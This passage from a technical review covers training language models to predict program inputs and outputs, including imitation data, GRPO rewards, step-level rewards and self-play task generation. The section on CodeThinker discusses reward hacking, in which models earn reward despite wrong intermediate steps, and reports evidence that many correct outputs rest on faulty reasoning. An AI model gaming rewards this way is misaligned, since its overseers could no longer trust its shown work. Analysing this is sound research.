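Training only on correct responses did no better than training on a random subset of similar size. The difference of 0.2 points is too small to show that filtering does harm, but it does show that wrong answers are less damaging than expected. This is surprising, because *SemCoder* discarded wrong answers, and so did Maimon and colleagues when they built about 80 million written descriptions of how programs run. Li and colleagues suggest that filtering makes the data less diverse. Presumably, the correct responses are mostly for easier programs, so a model trained only on them sees fewer hard ones. A response with a wrong final answer may also contain many correct steps.

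Replacing each wrong response with the correct answer and no reasoning raised the score on CRUXEval-O, which tests output prediction, from 64.9% to 67.6%, but lowered the overall average. The wider gains therefore seem to depend on the written reasoning.

Results from changing the format of the examples support this. When the prompt contained only the plain-language question and the response contained only the program, the average was 54.9, barely above the average without the extra stage. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because this version had far fewer examples, with each program appearing once however many inputs it has. But when the model wrote the program and then the reasoning, it averaged 56.9.

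More surprisingly, removing the program and training on only the question and the reasoning gave an average of 56.8, almost as high as with the program. A model can therefore get most of the benefit without reading any code in this stage. Without the program, CodeI/O is effectively a large set of word problems that programs helped to generate. This fits the coin example, where the response solved the puzzle without following the function. It also makes the results weaker evidence that simulating execution improves reasoning.

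CodeI/O's advantage may come from learning from a stronger model. To test this, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-V2.5 write new answers to the 3.5 million WebInstruct questions. Qwen and Llama both scored higher when trained on these answers than on the original ones, but lower than when trained on CodeI/O. So the teacher explains part of the advantage over WebInstruct, and the choice of questions explains some of the rest. The test doesn't separate general reasoning from practice at predicting inputs and outputs, because it uses the same 14-test average.

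Mixing a tenth of the CodeI/O data into instruction tuning raised Qwen's average score to 56.6. This improvement was three quarters of the gain from training on the full dataset in a separate stage.

### Had the models seen the test questions?

With so many source files, some test questions could have ended up in the training data. Li and colleagues searched for any run of 13 words that appeared in both, ignoring numbers and punctuation. They found overlaps in 21.5% of LeetCode-O questions and 5.1% of KorBench questions, which test reasoning with newly invented rules. For every other test, the figure was 0.1% or less.

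The KorBench matches were general text, such as the rules of Sudoku. The LeetCode-O matches came from related problems with similar descriptions, because the researchers had already removed the test problems. Leaving out the matching questions barely changed the gains. On LeetCode-O, Qwen gained 3.8 points on the full set and 3.9 without the matching questions, and Llama gained 9.4 on both.

This makes copied questions an unlikely explanation. However, a search for identical wording can miss questions that DeepSeek-V2.5 rephrased, and the researchers used rephrasing as part of making the data.

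### Newer models

Jung, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning*, tried the method on Qwen3 models, which already reason at length before answering. They used about 15,000 output-prediction examples with answers written by the larger Qwen3-32B. There was essentially no gain: the average over seven scores went from 56.7 to 56.9 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 58.2 to 57.8 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

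This training used less than half a percent as many examples as the original and only one of the two directions. The programs came from the Python-Edu files, the only part of the dataset listed on Li and colleagues' release page. Removing those files had hardly lowered Qwen's score. Still, the result shows that the gains on 2024 models don't automatically carry over to later ones.

Jung and colleagues got better results with worked answers based on execution traces. They ran each program, recorded the trace, and had Qwen3-32B rewrite it as ordinary reasoning. With the same source programs, the averages rose to 58.5 and 61.5. They also had OpenAI's o3 model check 200 sampled solutions. It judged the intermediate steps correct in 91.5% of the trace-based solutions and 73.0% of the CodeI/O-style ones. One CodeI/O-style solution got a rearrangement of the letters "hrf" wrong but still gave the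 correct final list.

These results don't necessarily contradict the finding that removing wrong answers doesn't help, because a filter on final answers keeps every response that made a mistake midway and recovered, while a trace can correct the individual steps. But the traces had to be turned into prose to be useful. Training on raw traces cut the 4-billion-parameter model's average to 36.4, which agrees with *SemCoder*'s finding that models learn more from explanations than from lists of values.

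The limits of this approach are disputed. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) fine-tuned QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, on traces translated into prose, but the model still failed at tasks that involve running an algorithm and then inverting it.

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Imitation Game* that the trouble comes from making training questions look like programming problems. When they gave a Qwen3 model programming-contest problems with specific inputs and asked for the answer, it began writing code in 38.7% of cases. When they rewrote the problems as everyday stories with the same logic, it did so in 0.7% of cases, and its accuracy rose from 23.8% to 42.2%.

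They then trained Qwen3-4B on about 114,000 such stories with reasoning based on traces. Its average score rose from 58.9 to 61.6 on general reasoning and from 64.2 to 65.0 on mathematics. Training on the original contest problems cut the two averages to 45.1 and 43.4, so imitating badly chosen examples can do serious harm. They also report that the method of Jung and colleagues lowered both averages, the opposite of what Jung and colleagues found. It would be unwise to rank the methods on this comparison, because every figure for another rival method, CoE, is identical to the figure for the original contest problems, with no explanation.

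*CodeReasoner* gives a reason why imitating answers about realistic code may teach little about execution. It examined 50 output questions from CRUXEval that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got wrong. In 47 of them, the model interpreted the program correctly but made a mistake while stepping through it. In one case, it correctly described a loop that runs only while the text contains the letter "a", but then entered the loop when the text was "biec".

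The researchers found that the programs in the SemCoder and CodeI/O data were often long but had simple logic. One example from SemCoder is a class with seven methods that mostly store and rename entries in a dictionary. A model can learn to explain such a program well while getting almost no practice at the step-by-step tracking it was failing at.

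## What does reinforcement learning add, and does it help to reward intermediate steps?

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts instead of a teacher's answers. Most work on input and output prediction uses group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematics.

### How GRPO works

The model makes a group of rollouts on the same task, and GRPO adjusts each one's reward R in the way described earlier. The result is the rollout's advantage:

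A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 2 of 8 rollouts are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the two correct rollouts more likely and the other six less likely. A correct rollout gets a larger advantage when correct rollouts are rarer, so if only one of the eight were correct, its advantage would be 2.65.

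If all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

GRPO also limits how far one batch can move the model. Let r be a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the rollout. Training maximises the average over all tokens of

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

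where "clip" keeps r between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, raising a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.60 in a correct rollout improves the score, but raising it further adds nothing. Many versions also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how well a rollout is going at each token. GRPO avoids the second network by comparing whole rollouts, but this gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If a rollout reaches the right answer through a mistake, the tokens that make up the mistake also get the +1.73 advantage.

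### Why the difficulty of the tasks matters

If a model solves a task with probability p, eight independent rollouts include both right and wrong answers with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This is 99% when p is one half, 57% when p is 10% or 90%, and 15% when p is 2% or 98%. Training therefore wastes most of the computation it spends on very easy and very hard tasks.

Larger groups of rollouts help but take more compute. At a solve rate of 10%, a group of four rollouts contains both correct and incorrect answers only 34% of the time, but a group of 32 does 97% of the time. Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with different group sizes. Its average on three output-prediction tests was 78.5% with 4 rollouts, 82.6% with 8, 82.9% with 16 and 83.6% with 32.

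The easier remedy is to choose better tasks. Tang and colleagues found that earlier datasets were badly matched to the models training on them. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct already solved about 70% of a sample of *SemCoder*'s tasks at the first attempt, while the larger QwQ-32B failed on 52.1% of a sample from CodeI/O. They therefore kept only tasks that the 7-billion-parameter model solved at most three times in ten.

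That rule keeps tasks the model never solved. This can make sense despite the arithmetic above, because the model improves during training. A task that starts at a 10% success rate can become more informative later, while one that starts at 70% soon stops being useful. Some of the tasks with no successes at the start will still never produce a correct rollout.

In *ASTOR*, Chen and colleagues update the choice of questions throughout training, favouring those whose recent rewards varied most and those on which the model has recently improved. For right-or-wrong rewards, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the solve rate, so it is highest when p is one half. Replacing this method with a random choice of questions lowered the first-attempt score on a set of programming exercises from 41.5% to 34.8%, but left CRUXEval-O almost unchanged, at 56.7% compared with 56.4%. With a newer model, Qwen3-8B,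 the method added about one point on each. The theoretical case for selecting tasks by difficulty is strong, but these results are only weak evidence that it improves output prediction.

### Rewarding only the final answer

*CodeReasoner* used the simplest reward, 2 points for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Its researchers first had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct imitate 17,332 worked answers from QwQ-32B, covering both input and output prediction. They then ran GRPO on 18,796 tasks, with five rollouts for each. To separate the effects of the two stages, they also tried each one alone:

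| Training | CRUXEval-O | CRUXEval-I | Average of eight scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 66.0 | 59.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 65.5 | 68.0 | 60.0 |
| Imitation only | 75.1 | 45.6 | 61.0 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 85.6 | 86.3 | 77.1 |

Imitation and reinforcement learning together added 18 points, but neither achieved much alone. Through imitation, the model learned to step through programs, which raised its output-prediction score, but it also picked up the teacher's habit of reconsidering without learning when to stop. In one input-prediction task, it correctly worked out that the missing argument could be a string or a list, then alternated between them without answering.

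Reinforcement learning largely fixed this, because an answer longer than 4,096 tokens earned no reward. The share of rollouts that ran over the limit fell from about 35% to 5%. Over the same period, the average reward rose from 0.6 to 1.8, which means the share of correct rollouts rose from 30% to 90%. Even if all the rollouts that stopped running over the limit became correct, they would account for only half of that 60-point rise, so the model must also have become more accurate when it finished within the limit.

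*CodeReasoner* attributes the weak result of reinforcement learning alone to the model's lack of knowledge about execution. This can't be the whole explanation, because Tang and colleagues later started from the same model, also skipped imitation, and raised their average from 60.8% to 71.4%. They used harder tasks and about 512,000 rollouts, compared with about 188,000 for *CodeReasoner*. Either difference could have contributed to the better result, but no experiment tests them separately.

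Some of the improvement may have little to do with execution. Chen and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on four different tasks, one of which was writing commit messages, the short notes that describe a change to a program. Training on input and output prediction raised the CRUXEval-O score from 41.0% to 53.5%, while training on commit messages raised it to 50.8%, more than three quarters of that gain. For Qwen3-8B, the scores were 56.3% before training, 63.1% after prediction training and 60.3% after commit-message training.

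This is likely because half of the reward in every task was for using the required format, so all four copies learned to reason first and put the answer in the right place. Comparing a trained model only with its untrained version therefore tends to overstate what the model has learned about programs.

To train one model on all four tasks together, *ASTOR* gives each task a utility score U, which combines how much its rewards vary with how closely its updates agree in direction with those of the other tasks. A batch of B questions is then divided up so that task k gets

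B × exp(U_k / τ) / Σ exp(U_j / τ)

questions. With τ = 1, a task whose utility is one point higher gets 2.7 times as many. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this gave 56.4% on CRUXEval-O, better than the copy trained only on prediction, but 52.2% on CRUXEval-I, compared with that copy's 54.4%. Mixing the four tasks equally gave 54.0% and 51.4%. Output prediction can therefore benefit from sharing a model with other coding tasks, although the reward still depends only on the final answer and its format.

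### Rewarding the steps as well

On REval, *CodeReasoner*'s accuracy on questions about which line runs next rose only from 49.7% to 51.4%, while its score for predicting outputs rose from 60.3% to 84.3%. Tang and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *CodeReasoner*, designed *ExecVerify* to close this gap by rewarding intermediate steps too.

They first had QwQ-32B write programs with steps worth asking about, at three levels for each method of Python's built-in types. The first level uses a single method call, the second adds a simple `if` or `for`, and the third nests loops and conditions up to three deep. One prompt was for a program that uses a `for` loop with an `if` inside it to test `rstrip`, which removes characters from the end of a string. After filtering, 65% of the tasks came from the third level, and the average program had about ten lines.

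The executor then records the trace of each program, and a script turns it into two kinds of questions. For the even-number function on [3, 4, 6], they might be:

- Which line runs immediately after `if n % 2 == 0:` has run for the first time? (`for n in nums:`, because 3 is odd)
- What are the value and type of `total` after `total += n` has run for the first time? (4; int)

The model answers up to ten such questions in the same response as the output. Its reward is

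R = 2 × ((1 − α) × R_output + α × R_steps),

where R_output is 1 if the output is right and 0 otherwise, and R_steps is the share of step questions it answers correctly. With α = 0.5, a correct output and four correct answers out of five earn 1.8 points, while a wrong output with every step right earns 1. Changing α to 0.25 or 0.75 moved the final average by less than 0.2 points.

Step questions also let the model learn from tasks it can already solve. Suppose all eight rollouts give the right output, but four of them answer all five step questions correctly and the other four answer only three correctly. If only the final answer is rewarded, every advantage is zero. With step rewards added, the rewards are 2.0 and 1.6, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The step rewards change which rollouts GRPO makes more likely, although every token within a rollout still gets the same advantage.

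Tang and colleagues compared four versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The three trained versions used the same 60,000 examples, split equally between input and output prediction. Two of them used half the examples for a supervised warm-up, in which the model imitated correct worked answers, and the other half for reinforcement learning.

| Training | CRUXEval-O | CRUXEval-I | REval, variables | REval, next line | Average of seven scores |
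|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 66.0 | 51.7 | 49.7 | 60.8 |
| Final-answer rewards | 74.9 | 76.5 | 65.1 | 50.4 | 71.4 |
| Warm-up, then final-answer rewards | 83.5 | 84.3 | 67.2 | 51.4 | 76.3 |
| Warm-up, then step rewards | 85.6 | 81.0 | 74.5 | 73.0 | 80.8 |

The final average is higher than the 77.9% scored by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model more than four times as large, without this training. The average is 4.5 points higher with step rewards, but over 90% of that gain comes from the two REval columns in the table, which cover the same kinds of questions that the model practised in training. The average of the other five scores rises only from 83.1% to 83.6%.

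Rewarding one kind of step also did little for the other. When the researchers rewarded only answers about the next line, the model got 74.7% on REval's next-line questions but 68.8% on its variable questions, barely above the 67.2% from final-answer rewards. When they rewarded only answers about variables, it got 75.7% on variables and 54.6% on the next line. If step rewards taught a general ability to follow a program's execution, more of the improvement should have carried over.

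They did help a little with predicting outputs, raising the three output scores by 2.1, 1.3 and 0.9 points. On a separate test of 241 programs that use outside libraries, accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.7%, or about five more correct answers.

Input prediction got worse, with CRUXEval-I falling from 84.3% to 81.0%. Step questions exist only for output prediction, so a predicted input still earns either full reward or none. The two versions with only one kind of step question also scored below 84.3% on CRUXEval-I, at 82.6% and 82.1%, so the drop is probably not due to chance in one training run. One possible cause is that output tasks have more influence on the model because their finer rewards produce useful differences between rollouts more often.

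*StepCodeReasoner* (2026) offers a way to check the steps in input prediction too. The model first proposes an input, then simulates the program on it one step at a time. Many inputs may be right, but each has its own trace, so the executor can run the program on the proposed input and check the simulation against the actual trace.

Tang and colleagues then tested whether the training helps with writing code. In a second stage, they gave the models programming problems and used the share of unit tests passed as the reward. These are the averages over nine scores:

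| Training before the code-writing stage | Average after it |
|---|---|
| None | 53.9 |
| Final-answer rewards | 54.6 |
| Warm-up, then final-answer rewards | 54.9 |
| Warm-up, then step rewards | 57.1 |

Without either stage, the model scored 51.0%. Practice at predicting inputs and outputs added at most one point to the score from the code-writing stage alone, and step rewards added another 2.2 points. This is better evidence for step rewards than the REval scores, because none of these tests includes questions about execution. The gain was largest on the easy problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, where step rewards raised the score from 69.5% to 74.5%. On the full BigCodeBench, which tests the use of software libraries, the score fell from 49.6% to 49.4%.

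### Stopping credit at the first mistake

Qin and colleagues object that *ExecVerify* scores each step question separately. A model can get an early step wrong, answer later questions as if it had got that step right, and still earn nearly full marks. They see this as a form of reward hacking, where a model earns reward without doing the task properly.

In their method, *CodeThinker*, the model divides the program into blocks and writes out the values of all the variables after each one. A block counts only if it and every block before it are right:

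R_steps = 2 × (weight of the blocks before the first mistake) / (weight of all blocks)

The weights reflect how many branches and loops a block contains. The final answer can earn another 2 points, but only if every block is right.

The even-number function would have four blocks: the `def` line, `total = 0`, the loop, and the `return` line. With the usual way of counting branches, the loop has a weight of 3 because it contains a `for` and an `if`, and the other blocks each have a weight of 1. If the model also adds the 3 and finishes the loop with a total of 13, it earns 2 × 2/6 = 0.67, compared with 4 for a perfect answer.

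This example also shows a weakness of the method, which treats an outermost loop as one block and doesn't check what happens inside it. By the end of this loop, `total` already holds the final answer, so checking the block is almost the same as checking the output. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their blocks may be too coarse for loops whose variables change quickly.

The method also changes how the model samples. The model generates four of the eight rollouts in the ordinary way and the other four block by block. After each block, the method drops the lower-scoring attempts and continues from copies of the best.

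For training, they built a set of 9,142 examples from 651 LeetCode solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on it and averaged the results over three output-prediction tests. Adding the parts of the method in turn gives:

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| Warm-up only | 72.7 |
| Plus reinforcement learning with final-answer rewards | 80.6 |
| Plus step rewards | 81.5 |
| Plus block-by-block sampling | 82.6 |

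Rewarding final answers accounts for about 80% of the improvement over the warm-up. Step rewards add 0.9 points, close to the modest gain in output prediction from *ExecVerify*. The rule that withholds the final-answer reward until every block is right adds 0.2 points.

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a 2026 survey, recommends nearly the opposite arrangement for writing code, with the final tests as the main reward and step rewards only as a supplement. One method it describes rewards reasoning only when the finished code is correct. Only 0.2 points depended on the order of the conditions in this experiment, so the order doesn't seem to matter much for output prediction.

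Qin and colleagues' own measurements cast doubt on their claim that their reward completely solves reward hacking. The share of blocks that the model completes before its first mistake rose from 14.6% to 55.1%, a large improvement. But if the average share is 55.1%, at most 55.1% of the answers can be right in every block, while 82.6% have the right output. At least a quarter of the answers must therefore reach the right output despite a fault in the written steps. Some of these faults may be wrongly divided blocks rather than wrong values.

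The same study retrained the earlier methods on the LeetCode data. The *CodeReasoner* method, with only final-answer rewards, averaged 79.2%, and *ExecVerify* averaged 77.4%. Final-answer rewards also came out ahead on the other four models tested. This appears to contradict Tang and colleagues, but there are reasons to be careful:

- The three tests cover only output prediction, where step questions had never helped much.
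- In the *ExecVerify* example that Qin and colleagues print, three of the five step questions ask what follows a line that never ran, or never ran a second time. The correct answer to all three is −1. Tang and colleagues describe asking only about lines that did run.
- On two of the older models, the *ExecVerify* version scored below the untrained model with one worked example in its prompt (33.7% and 35.6% for Llama 3 8B). Tang and colleagues report clear gains on that model, so the retraining may simply have gone wrong there.

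Training with *CodeThinker* did little for related skills that it didn't cover. The model's average score on code-writing tests rose by 0.1 points, and its score for predicting the next line fell from 47.2% to 44.5%. This fits the narrow gains from *ExecVerify*, since *CodeThinker* rewards correct predictions of the values after each block but doesn't train the model to predict which line comes next.

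### Learning the steps directly from traces

Tang and colleagues argue for reinforcement learning partly because imitation learning provides no way to check the steps in a teacher's explanation. That objection doesn't apply if the steps come from the executor. Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025), in *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand*, collected about 300,000 Python functions, generated inputs for them, and recorded more than 1.5 million runs. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to write out the trace before giving the output, without using reinforcement learning.

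They compared several ways of writing the trace. The full version lists every variable after each line, as in the earlier scratchpad work of Nye and colleagues, and the compact version lists only the variables that changed. In a third version, which they call a dynamic scratchpad, the model sees only the current state, predicts the next one, and then starts again from there. On CRUXEval-O, the results were:

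| Training | Correct outputs |
|---|---|
| None | 37.8 |
| Output only, no trace | 49.3 |
| Full trace | 78.7 |
| Compact trace | 79.7 |
| Dynamic scratchpad, line by line | 73.3 |

For comparison, *CodeReasoner* raised the closely related Llama 3 8B from 39.3% to 71.0% on the same test with imitation and reinforcement learning. The comparison shows that a model can become good at predicting outputs without any reward, given enough correct traces. It doesn't show that traces are a more efficient way to learn, because *CodeReasoner* used about 36,000 examples. With the full trace, the written steps were also much more reliable than in *CodeThinker*. Of the answers, 78.7% had the right output and 75.5% were right at every step.

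Small errors still add up. The line-by-line model predicted 96.3% of individual states perfectly, over runs averaging 8.3 steps. If errors were independent, it would get about 73% of outputs right (0.963^8.3), which matches the result. A version that worked through Python's lower-level instructions got 98.8% of individual steps right, over runs of about 39 steps. The same calculation predicts 63%, but it scored 73.5%, so its errors must have been concentrated in certain programs. Many of the remaining mistakes involved finding a character's position in a string or applying a built-in string method, which the model can't break down into smaller steps.

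The dynamic scratchpad was more useful for long runs, because the model doesn't need the whole history in its context. One test program counts the steps a Collatz sequence takes to reach 1. Each step halves the number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one. The model using a line-by-line dynamic scratchpad got eight of nine starting numbers right, while the model using the full trace got four. On a program that simulates a binary counter, the scratchpad model made 14,055 correct predictions in a row.

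Armengol-Estapé and colleagues also tested each kind of data as a tenth of the mix in general code training. Compact traces raised the HumanEval score from 56.7% to 58.5%, which is three more problems out of 164. Training on outputs without traces left the HumanEval score unchanged but cut the first-attempt score on MBPP from 52.2% to 23.8%.

Training on one prediction task also seemed to harm the other. Training on output prediction raised CRUXEval-O from 36.4% to 41.8% but lowered CRUXEval-I from 42.9% to 41.1%. Training on input prediction raised CRUXEval-I to 43.8% but lowered CRUXEval-O to 34.8%. Both losses are under two points, close to the random variation expected on this test, but input prediction also fell when Tang and colleagues added step rewards for outputs alone.

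## Can a model write its own tasks?

Most of the training described so far used a fixed set of programs, written in advance by people or by another model. In self-play, a model writes new tasks throughout training and learns by attempting them. Zhao and colleagues applied this idea to code triples in the Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR). AZR's test scores rose without any outside training problems. Most of the rise seems to come from practice at solving tasks, with much less from learning to write better ones.

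### How the loop works

One language model writes tasks as the proposer and attempts them as the solver. The two roles differ only in the prompt, and training in either role updates the same parameters.

The model started from one seed program, a function that returns its input unchanged, though Zhao and colleagues say it could have started without it. Before training, the model wrote 256 valid triples. These went into two stores, called buffers, one for input prediction and one for output prediction. A third buffer held program-induction tasks made from the same programs.

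Each round of training then goes as follows:

1. For input and output prediction, the system picks six past triples at random from the relevant buffer and puts them in the prompt. The model has to write a program and an input that differ from these and take several steps to work through.
2. The executor runs the program, applies the validity filters and records the output. Every valid triple enters the buffer, however easy or hard it is.
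3. For program induction, the system picks a stored program. The model writes ten inputs for it and a short message to the solver, and the executor supplies the outputs.
4. The model attempts 64 tasks of each kind. If it has written too few valid ones, the system adds older tasks from the buffers.
5. The system updates the model using the rewards for both its proposals and its answers.

In one induction task, the stored program replaced each number in a list using a table (0 becomes 2, 1 becomes 3, 2 becomes 1, 3 becomes 0, and 4 stays the same) and added up the results. One of the model's ten inputs was [1, 2, 3], which gives 3 + 1 + 0 = 4. In its message, the model described the function only as turning a list of whole numbers into one whole number, so the solver had to work out the table from five examples.

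### Rewarding the proposer

To judge how hard a proposed task is, the current model attempts it eight times. If s is the solve rate, the proposer's reward is 1 − s, except that it is 0 when s is 0 or 1:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0 |

A proposal that fails the filters earns −1.

The table seems to favour tasks that the solver gets right one time in eight, but such tasks are risky for the proposer, because all eight attempts may fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected reward is

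(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸.

The second term is the chance that every attempt fails. The expected reward is highest, at 0.65, when p is about 0.26. It falls to 0.13 at p = 0.02. So on average, the reward favours tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time.

AZR compares each reward with the average for the same kind of task and the same role, proposing or answering. With three kinds of task, that makes six averages. Suppose the average reward is 0.3 for proposing output tasks and 0.7 for answering them. A proposal with a reward of 0.5 is better than usual, so AZR makes similar proposals more likely. If both roles shared a single average of 0.5, the model would learn nothing from that proposal.

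AZR also differs from GRPO in training on one answer per task rather than a group, so it gives a correct answer the same credit whether the task was easy or hard.

### What the training achieved

Zhao and colleagues trained six models and tested them on three sets of code-writing problems and six sets of mathematics problems. The overall score gives the code average and the mathematics average equal weight:

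| Starting model | Code | Mathematics | Overall | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 55.5 → 58.2 | 28.7 → 41.9 | 42.1 → 50.1 | 8.0 |
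| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 | 13.2 |

The paper's text gives the gains for the two larger Coder models as 10.2 and 13.2 points, but its results table gives 10.5 and 13.5. The scores support the figures in the text.

Among the Coder models, the gain grows steadily with size. Among the general Qwen models, it grows only from 7.0 to 8.0 points, so most of the evidence for a trend comes from the three Coder runs.

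How AZR compares with ordinary reinforcement learning depends on the starting model. Starting from the 7B Coder, AZR scored 50.4, higher than every rival 7B model in the paper, including Open-Reasoner-Zero, which scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 mathematics and science problems. But Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the general Qwen2.5 7B. From that model, AZR scored 46.8, barely above SimpleRL-Zoo, which scored 46.3 using 8,500 mathematics problems. On Llama 3.1 8B, AZR gained 3.2 points and SimpleRL-Zoo gained 4.5. AZR uses no human-written problems, yet it looks roughly competitive with methods that train on them.

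The size of the gains is less certain. Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues (2026) point out in *GASP* that the released 7B Coder model came from a single run, and that Zhao and colleagues picked the best saved version using the same tests they report. Picking the best of many versions this way tends to inflate the scores.

*CompassPlay* (2026), which proposes a different reward for the proposer, trained the 7B Coder model with AZR's method three times and averaged the scores over the last quarter of each run. Both studies used four of the same mathematics tests, on which the untrained model averaged 33.3% in one study and 33.9% in the other. Zhao and colleagues' model finished at 51.2%, while the three new runs averaged about 40.4%. The new runs also improved on the untrained model, but by only a little over a third as much. They were shorter, at 200 steps compared with 350, which may account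 for part of the difference.

### Does the proposer need training?

Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, using the general 7B model:

| Version | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 39.8 |
| Full system | 46.8 |
| Only the solver's answers trained | 45.4 |
| No past examples in the proposer's prompt | 43.8 |

Training only the solver cost 1.4 points, so it kept 80% of the gain. Removing the past examples cost 3.0 points, more than twice as much. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the examples help the model to write more varied tasks. (Removing whole kinds of task also lowered the score.)

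*CompassPlay* also found that training the proposer adds little. A run that trained only the solver roughly matched AZR's full method on mathematics tests and scored 1.9 points lower on coding tests. In both studies, the proposer still changed over time when it was not trained directly, because it shares its parameters with the solver.

Zhao and colleagues tried other ways to improve the tasks, with little success. Extra rewards for complex or unusual programs made no significant difference. They asked the proposer to build new programs out of older ones, but the new program often just returned the older one's result, which made the task no harder. When they started the buffers with LeetCode problems, scores on coding tests rose sooner but levelled off at about the same point, and mathematics scores ended up lower.

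Removing comments from the proposed programs, to make the tasks harder, caused a large drop in performance. Zhao and colleagues think the comments act as hints that make some otherwise impossible tasks solvable.

During training, the proposer's programs became more complex and more varied by several automatic measures. But a complicated program can still make an easy task. In one example from the paper, a long function is supposed to rebuild a jumbled list as a matrix, and its comments describe zigzag patterns and a special rule for prime numbers. The code uses only the list's length, not its values, and the rule for primes has no effect. The solver can therefore produce the recorded output with any list of 20 items.

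Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, measured difficulty more directly. They collected 800 output-prediction tasks from different stages of AZR's training and had the trained and untrained 7B Coder models attempt each one eight times. They found that the proposer did write harder tasks as training progressed.

They also tried aiming for a 50% solve rate, where right-or-wrong rewards vary most, by replacing AZR's reward with

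1 − 2 × |s − 0.5|,

again with 0 at the extremes. A task solved four times out of eight now earns 1, and one solved twice earns 0.5. Final accuracy on their validation data fell by 2%. That is a small change, but it gives no reason to prefer the 50% target.

### Does self-play add new abilities?

A model can score better on a first attempt without being able to solve any new problems. If it solves a problem 5% of the time before training and 25% afterwards, its pass@1 is five times higher, but its pass@100 was already above 99% before training.

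Chae and colleagues found that, on code-writing and mathematics tests, the 3B and 7B models trained with AZR did better than their starting models when k was small. When k was large, the starting models did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. The training seems mainly to have made the models more reliable at what they could already do.

Entropy fell during training, which fits this explanation. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token, so when it falls, repeated attempts cover fewer approaches. Entropy fell more slowly in a 3B run that did not train the proposer.

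Chae and colleagues also argue that self-play can never produce a solution that the starting model gives zero probability. This limit rarely applies strictly, because language models give almost any text some tiny probability. In practice, though, training can't reward a solution that the model never writes. Training on easier tasks first might help by gradually making the right steps more likely.

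Jana and colleagues tested that idea. They looked for LiveCodeBench contest problems that the 7B Coder model could not solve in 100 attempts, whether before training, at any saved point in three ordinary reinforcement learning runs, or after AZR training. One more filtering run left 146 problems, which they call goalposts.

Their proposer is given a goalpost problem and writes an easier version. They accept this version if the solver gets it right between 30% and 70% of the time. The proposer then writes a harder version of the easier problem, without access to the goalpost, and the solver must get this one right between 10% and 50% of the time. For example, one goalpost is to find how far someone in iron armour can move around a grid of magnets. The easier version is to find the largest open area in a maze, and the harder one adds diagonal connections. The solver practises on these versions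 as program-induction, input-prediction or output-prediction tasks, chosen at random.

These are the results on 216 newer contest problems, in percent:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6 | 29.7 |
| AZR (released model) | 17.5 | 31.2 |
| *GASP* | 18.3 | 33.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on real problems | 18.9 | 33.1 |
| *GASP* and real problems together | 19.9 | 34.5 |

AZR's advantage over the untrained model shrinks from 3.9 points with one attempt to 1.5 with twenty, in line with what Chae and colleagues found. *GASP* still leads by 4.0 points with twenty attempts. Jana and colleagues used this test to pick their best saved versions, so their scores may be somewhat inflated too.

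Across three runs, models trained with *GASP* solved 11 of the 146 goalposts at least once. AZR solved none, but the comparison is unfair because Jana and colleagues had removed every problem that AZR could solve. A model that solved a problem at one point in training often failed it at the next. Still, the models occasionally solved problems that had been out of reach, which is modest evidence that well-chosen practice tasks can extend what a model can do.

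### Rewarding tasks for what they teach

A model can learn much more from one task than from another with the same solve rate. *CompassPlay* therefore ignores the exact solve rate, as long as it is not 0 or 1, and estimates how training on the task would affect a chosen goal. The goal is represented by 32 mathematics problems with worked solutions, which the model does not see when it writes tasks and does not train on.

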